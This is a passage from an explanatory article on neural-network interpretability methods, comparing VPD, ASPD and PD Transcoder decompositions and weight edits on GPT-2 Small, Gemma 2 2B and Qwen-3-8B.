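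They compared it with LoRA, the cheap form of finetuning that also appeared in the steering tests. They trained each LoRA to predict "o" in the right places while leaving other predictions alone, then measured side effects in two ways:

| LoRA's training data | Side effects within 20 tokens of the emoticon | Side effects in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | Smaller than with the manual edit | Larger than with the manual edit |
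| 947 examples | Smaller than with the manual edit | Smaller than with the manual edit |

Ordinary finetuning was therefore better with enough examples. Bushnaq and colleagues call their edit a proof of concept and say they chose the task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it. They used the first editing technique they tried. A write direction that avoids disturbing the last layer might have fewer side effects.

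The edit could still be useful when nobody has labelled examples, but in this experiment the labels also came from VPD. The researchers chose LoRA's training examples by finding tokens where the subcomponent was important, and they measured success on tokens where it was active. The test shows that the edit changes what the subcomponent does, but it can't show how many emoticons the subcomponent misses.

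### What remains unexplained

The explanation of the princess prompt is an attribution graph, and nobody could calculate the model's output from it. Each connection is the gradient between two subcomponents multiplied by the strength and importance of the first. In the earlier layer that computes squares, the output at x = 1.5 is 2.5 and the gradient is 3. The attribution would be 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, although x contributes only 2.5. Even a correct attribution would describe only one input and would not show that the layer computes a square.

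To explain the network's computation, researchers would need to describe how subcomponents combine at the neurons between them. Bushnaq and colleagues roughly estimated how often two subcomponents in the same MLP matrix strongly affect the same neurons on the same token. Most pairs interacted little, but a few subcomponents interacted with almost all the others. They see this as reason for some optimism that the interactions will be simple enough to describe.

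VPD's measure of simplicity also covers only part of what makes a computation simple. It favors short descriptions of the weights used on each token, and a rank-one subcomponent counts as one small piece. In an MLP, though, that piece can feed up to 3,072 neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Two subcomponents that count equally could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to understand. The researchers know of no general measure that avoids this problem, and they treat description length as a stand-in for one.

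Another objection is that VPD relies on different mechanisms mattering on different tokens. The previous-token pair shows that it can find a mechanism that is nearly always in use. But if two mechanisms in the same matrix were both needed on every token, VPD would have little basis for separating them. In the earlier example of a layer that copies a two-dimensional input, if inputs could point in any direction, almost all would need both parts of any split, so nothing would favour one split over another. This could matter for safety, because a mechanism behind a model's goals or long-term planning might be active on a large share of tokens.

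VPD also leaves researchers to do most of the work of assembling mechanisms. Each subcomponent it produces is part of a single matrix, but a mechanism may span several. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token. This method could miss the connection between the two steps of an induction head, which happen at different tokens. The team rarely used the groups, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents separately.

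Finally, VPD uses activations to explain the weights. The network that predicts importance takes as input the activations entering all 24 matrices at every token in the text. To predict importance at one token, it also uses activations from later tokens, because information stored at one token may matter only when the model predicts a word further on. Going by its dimensions, this network has about 540 million weights, 19 times as many as the matrices that VPD decomposes. It will probably have to be bigger for larger models.

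The ablations constrain its predictions by testing whether they are right, but they don't show why a subcomponent matters on one token and not on another. The reason is hidden inside a network much larger than the one under study.

Researchers can sometimes work out from the subcomponents why one of them responds strongly to a word but is important only in some contexts. One query subcomponent in the second layer responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but is usually important only when "it" or "there" comes earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to two subcomponents of the key matrix that respond to those earlier words. Without a matching key, the query subcomponent has almost no effect on attention, however strongly it responds to the verb.

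## Decomposing activations and weights together in Qwen-3-8B

VPD uses a large, uninterpreted network to decide from activations which subcomponents matter on a token. In September 2026, Tue Cao, Lisiane Pruinelli and My Thai proposed a more readable replacement for that network in *Weights Read and Write Features*. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a sparse code like an SAE's and uses each unit of the code to switch one piece of a weight matrix on or off. If this works, researchers don't have to choose between interpreting activations and interpreting weights. Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on single matrices from three models. The largest, Qwen-3-8B, has over 100 times as many parameters as the model VPD decomposed.

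### Many ways to split the same weights

The earlier layer that copies its input could be split in more than one way, and the same is true of weight matrices in general. If a matrix is the sum of two rank-one pieces, then for any number t

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = u₁(v₁ − t v₂)ᵀ + (u₂ + t u₁)v₂ᵀ

The second piece on the right gains t u₁v₂ᵀ and the first loses the same amount.

Every method therefore needs a criterion for choosing a split. VPD chooses pieces so that few are needed on each token. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) selects pieces that each depend on only a few input coordinates and affect only a few output coordinates. Cao and colleagues choose pieces that match something in the activations, because activations show which parts of a matrix the model uses.

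Activations constrain a split only along the directions that the data cover. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a 12-layer language model using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The pieces reproduced the model's answers, but removing them disrupted the model on other text, because training on two prompts had left the pieces arbitrary along every direction that those prompts don't use. Adding ordinary text to the training fixed the problem.

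### Reading, gating and writing

Like a VPD subcomponent, an ASPD component reads the matrix's input x along a direction v and writes along a direction u. Instead of a graded importance, it has a gate g, which is either 0 or 1. The components together reconstruct the matrix's output y as

ŷ = g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

For example, if x is (3, 1), v is (1, 2) and u is (0, 1), the component writes (0, 5) when its gate is open and nothing when it is closed.

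The sparse code determines which gates open. It is in effect an SAE of the residual stream r, with about 32 units active on an average token. When a unit fires, the gate with the same number opens. For example, if unit 7 fires on the names of car makers, component 7 of the matrix is on for exactly those tokens, so a researcher can describe the component by what its unit fires on.

Cao and colleagues would ideally have established these links by intervention. They would remove each component and measure which features change, or remove each feature and measure which gates change, and then penalise the total change so that each component affects few features. With 36,864 components and as many features, they would have to consider about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. Sharing one code instead takes less compute, but it guarantees only that a component and a feature occur together,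 not that either affects the other.

Training minimises three terms:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ₁‖r − r̂‖² + λ₂ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term makes the components reproduce the matrix's output, whereas VPD measures errors mainly at the end of the model. The second term makes the code describe the activation, and r̂ is the decoder's reconstruction. In practice, the third term is unnecessary because BatchTopK sets the average number of active units.

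The second term reintroduces the reconstruction error of SAEs, but the error has a different effect. The matrix never receives r̂, because the components read the original x. In the opening example, where an SAE dropped the 0.2 from (1.0, 0.2), any component with an open gate could still read it. Information is lost when the code has no unit for some property. No gate then opens for that property, and the matrix's response to it disappears unless a component that is on for another reason supplies it.

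The gates also reflect how a sparse code divides activations into features. If the code has a unit for red squares, the matrix gets a component for red squares, even if the matrix only processes colour. A gate can also depend on information that the matrix doesn't receive, because it is computed from the residual stream instead of x. Cao and colleagues chose the residual stream because most components almost never fired when the gates were computed from activations inside a layer. For the output matrix of an attention layer, they use the residual stream after the layer's result has been added, so the gate can depend on the output it helps to reconstruct. They assume that a component tied to a feature the matrix doesn't use will end up with small weights.

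### Transcoders as a special case

If we drop the activation loss and open each gate exactly when v·x is positive, the component writes ReLU(v·x)u, as a transcoder latent does without its offset. Cao and colleagues conclude that a transcoder is a parameter decomposition method. Their version, the PD Transcoder, replaces one matrix, whereas an ordinary transcoder replaces a whole MLP layer, including its nonlinearity.

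This weakens one argument for preferring parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues object that transcoders are hard to relate to the network's parameters and nonlinearities because they use functions of a different form. Like VPD, a PD Transcoder keeps the network's nonlinearities and consists of gated rank-one matrices. The remaining difference is that VPD's pieces must add up to the original matrix and withstand ablation, whereas the training of a PD Transcoder or of ASPD imposes neither constraint.

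Gated components can reproduce a layer's outputs exactly without adding up to its weights. Suppose a layer copies its input, and its inputs always lie along (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8). One component reads and writes (1, 0), and another reads and writes (0.6, 0.8). The copy is exact when only the gate of the component that matches the input is open. With both gates open, the components turn (1, 0) into (1.36, 0.48), while the layer's own weights leave it unchanged.

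In a better pair, the first component reads (1, −0.75) and writes (1, 0), and the second reads (0, 1.25) and writes (0.6, 0.8). Neither responds to the other's input, and they sum exactly to the layer's weights. ASPD's loss is the same for both pairs, because each reconstructs every input perfectly with one gate open. VPD's random ablations would rule out the earlier pair, because a supposedly unimportant component would make the output wrong whenever it was partly on.

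The difference matters for editing. Suppose a researcher wants the layer to stop copying (0.6, 0.8) and subtracts the second component from its weights. With the better pair, the layer still maps (1, 0) to (1, 0), but with the first pair it maps (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48).

### Results on three models

Cao and colleagues decomposed the first matrix of an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of an MLP layer in Gemma 2 2B and the output matrix of an attention layer in Qwen-3-8B. They trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens with a target L0 of 32. They tested ASPD, PD Transcoder, standard VPD and "VPD + local loss", which adds ASPD's first loss term to VPD.

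The intruder score is a language model's accuracy on an odd-one-out test like the one in the VPD experiments, where guessing gives 0.20. Overlap is the average fraction of token types that two components share, so a lower value means less repetition. Each cell gives the intruder score, then the overlap.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68, 0.01 | 0.62, 0.03 | 0.57, 0.03 |
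| PD Transcoder | 0.54, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.05 |
| VPD | 0.37, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.44 | 0.22, 0.18 |
| VPD + local loss | 0.43, 0.00 | 0.25, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.24 |

VPD's components were no more coherent than chance on Gemma and barely above chance on Qwen. But ASPD did no better than the PD Transcoder on Qwen, with intruder scores within each other's margins of error. The transcoder doesn't reconstruct the residual stream, so the Qwen result is little evidence for decomposing activations and weights together, though the evidence from Gemma is much stronger.

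As in the earlier odd-one-out tests, these scores depend only on when a component is on. ASPD's gates are the units of a sparse code trained partly to describe the residual stream, so one would expect an SAE to score well too.

Two further tests involve the weights. For the first, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and found the latent that each component affects most. A language model then rated whether the component and the latent fire on texts with similar meanings, from 1 (different) to 3 (similar). The matching score is the average rating minus the average for random pairs. For the second, they picked a target latent, subtracted from the matrix the components that affect it most, and measured that latent's share of the total change across the SAE's latents. The editing ratio is this share divided by the share when the same number of random components are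 subtracted. Each cell gives the matching score, then the editing ratio for a single target.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 1.02, 3.1 | 0.30, 2.7 | 0.61, 6.7 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.94, 3.0 | 0.27, 4.3 | 0.64, 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.31, 0.9 | −0.02, 0.5 | 0.17, 0.9 |
| VPD + local loss | 0.45, 0.3 | 0.07, 0.7 | 0.10, 1.1 |

ASPD's edits on Qwen were about as precise as the transcoder's, although its ratio was much higher (6.7 compared with 2.5). The target latent received 5.3% of the change with ASPD, 5.0% with the transcoder, and 2.0% with VPD, and the rest fell on other latents. ASPD's ratio was higher than the transcoder's mainly because random edits were less precise with ASPD.

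The editing test also misses the kind of damage in the copying example, because Cao and colleagues measured changes only on tokens where a target latent was active. If subtracting the component for (0.6, 0.8) corrupts (1, 0), the damage appears on tokens without the target.

Both tests use an SAE to define a meaningful unit, which favours methods whose components resemble SAE latents. If the network's own units do not match those latents, a method that found the network's units could score badly.

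### How GPT-2 Small chooses a name

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small together into 442,368 components. They used these components to study how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification. In 2022, other researchers had identified the attention heads that take part in this task, so Cao and colleagues looked for the components inside those heads.

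They linked components with the same product of strength and dot product as for transcoder latents, counting only tokens where the second component's gate is open. The resulting account has four steps:

1. In a layer 3 head, the second "John" attends to the first, and a component writes that the name is a repeat.
2. A layer 4 head marks "went" as following a name. A layer 5 head attends from the second "John" to "went" and also writes that the name is a repeat.
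3. A layer 8 head receives both signals. At the final "to" it attends to the second "John" and writes directions that suppress certain names.
4. A layer 9 head then attends from "to" to "Mary" and writes directions that promote female names and suppress male ones.

To test the third step, Cao and colleagues removed one pair of components from the layer 8 head's query and key matrices. Attention from "to" to "John" fell sharply. This is good evidence that the pair produces the attention pattern, but they didn't measure how much it matters for the answer.

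The account is also coarser than the behaviour it explains. The decomposition found no component specific to "Mary" in the layer 9 head, only components for names and for women. These explain why the model prefers a woman's name to "John", but not how it would choose between "Mary" and "Anna". Some components also have the same meaning by construction, because the query, key and value matrices of a layer share one set of gates. Component 1178 firing on "John" in all three matrices is therefore a single finding.

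A second example traces a path through an MLP layer, from a component for NBC, ABC and Fox to one for news in general. Their dot product leaves out the nonlinearity between the layer's two matrices, so it suggests a connection but doesn't show how the neurons compute it.

### Whether VPD had a fair test

Errors in a single matrix of a deep model may barely change the final output, which would leave VPD with a weak training signal. Yan and colleagues had a similar problem in their own single-matrix tests. Standard VPD didn't stay close enough to the original model to be compared with the other methods, so they used a version trained on the matrix's local output.

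This supports Cao and colleagues' claim that a local loss helps, but it also means that VPD's scores on Gemma and Qwen may be weak evidence of how it would do on a whole model. They also describe training VPD on all of GPT-2 Small, but the scores they report for it come from single matrices. They used the same loss weights for standard VPD on all three models.

The scores also depend on how an active component is defined. With Bushnaq and colleagues' importance threshold of 0.1, standard VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 Small rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as the PD Transcoder's. Standard VPD's score stayed near chance on Gemma (0.22) and Qwen (0.26). VPD with the local loss reached 0.38 on Gemma, above the transcoder's 0.29 but well below ASPD's 0.62.

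Vigouroux and Sharkey's work gives some reason to think that ablation-based methods can support edits in deeper models. In their 12-layer model, about the size of GPT-2 Small, they decomposed the mechanisms behind the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts and found 248 subcomponents. Removing the subcomponents specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When they swapped the directions that two pairs of subcomponents write, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They note that short memorised phrases are relatively easy to edit, and nobody has tried ASPD on the same task.

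### What the ablation losses do

Cao and colleagues left out VPD's two constraints after testing them. They added each one separately to the PD Transcoder, with these effects on its intruder score:

| Training | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Components must add up to the matrix | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Output must withstand random ablations | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

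Most other scores fell too. But Cao and colleagues never added both constraints to the transcoder, although the two are meant to work together. They also couldn't include adversarial ablations without changing the transcoder's design. A lower intruder score also doesn't show that a decomposition has become less faithful.

Results for VPD with the local loss are more mixed. Removing the ablation loss raised the intruder score slightly on Gemma and Qwen but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.28 on GPT-2 Small. It also made edits less precise. On Qwen, the share of the change that fell on a single target dropped from 2.1% to 0.1%. One would expect this if ablation training makes components safer to remove. Cao and colleagues still think the ablation loss provides important properties, including protection against feature splitting, but they doubt whether fully independent components can be found in practice.

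A fair comparison would use each method to decompose the same matrices, preferably those of a whole model, and would tune each method for that model. It would also have to compare decompositions that lose the same amount of performance. Cao and colleagues set a common target L0 but don't report how much each decomposition raises the model's loss, so one decomposition might be more readable because it leaves out more. Yan and colleagues compare circuits only between replacements whose cross-entropy losses differ by at most 0.001, and the same rule would work here.

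The methods would then need to undergo the same random and adversarial ablations, and tests of edits would have to count damage on tokens where the target is absent. ASPD might fail such tests because it isn't trained for them, though its components might still be robust. Training each method from several random seeds would also show whether tying weights to activations narrows down the possible decompositions, which is Cao and colleagues' stated reason for tying them.
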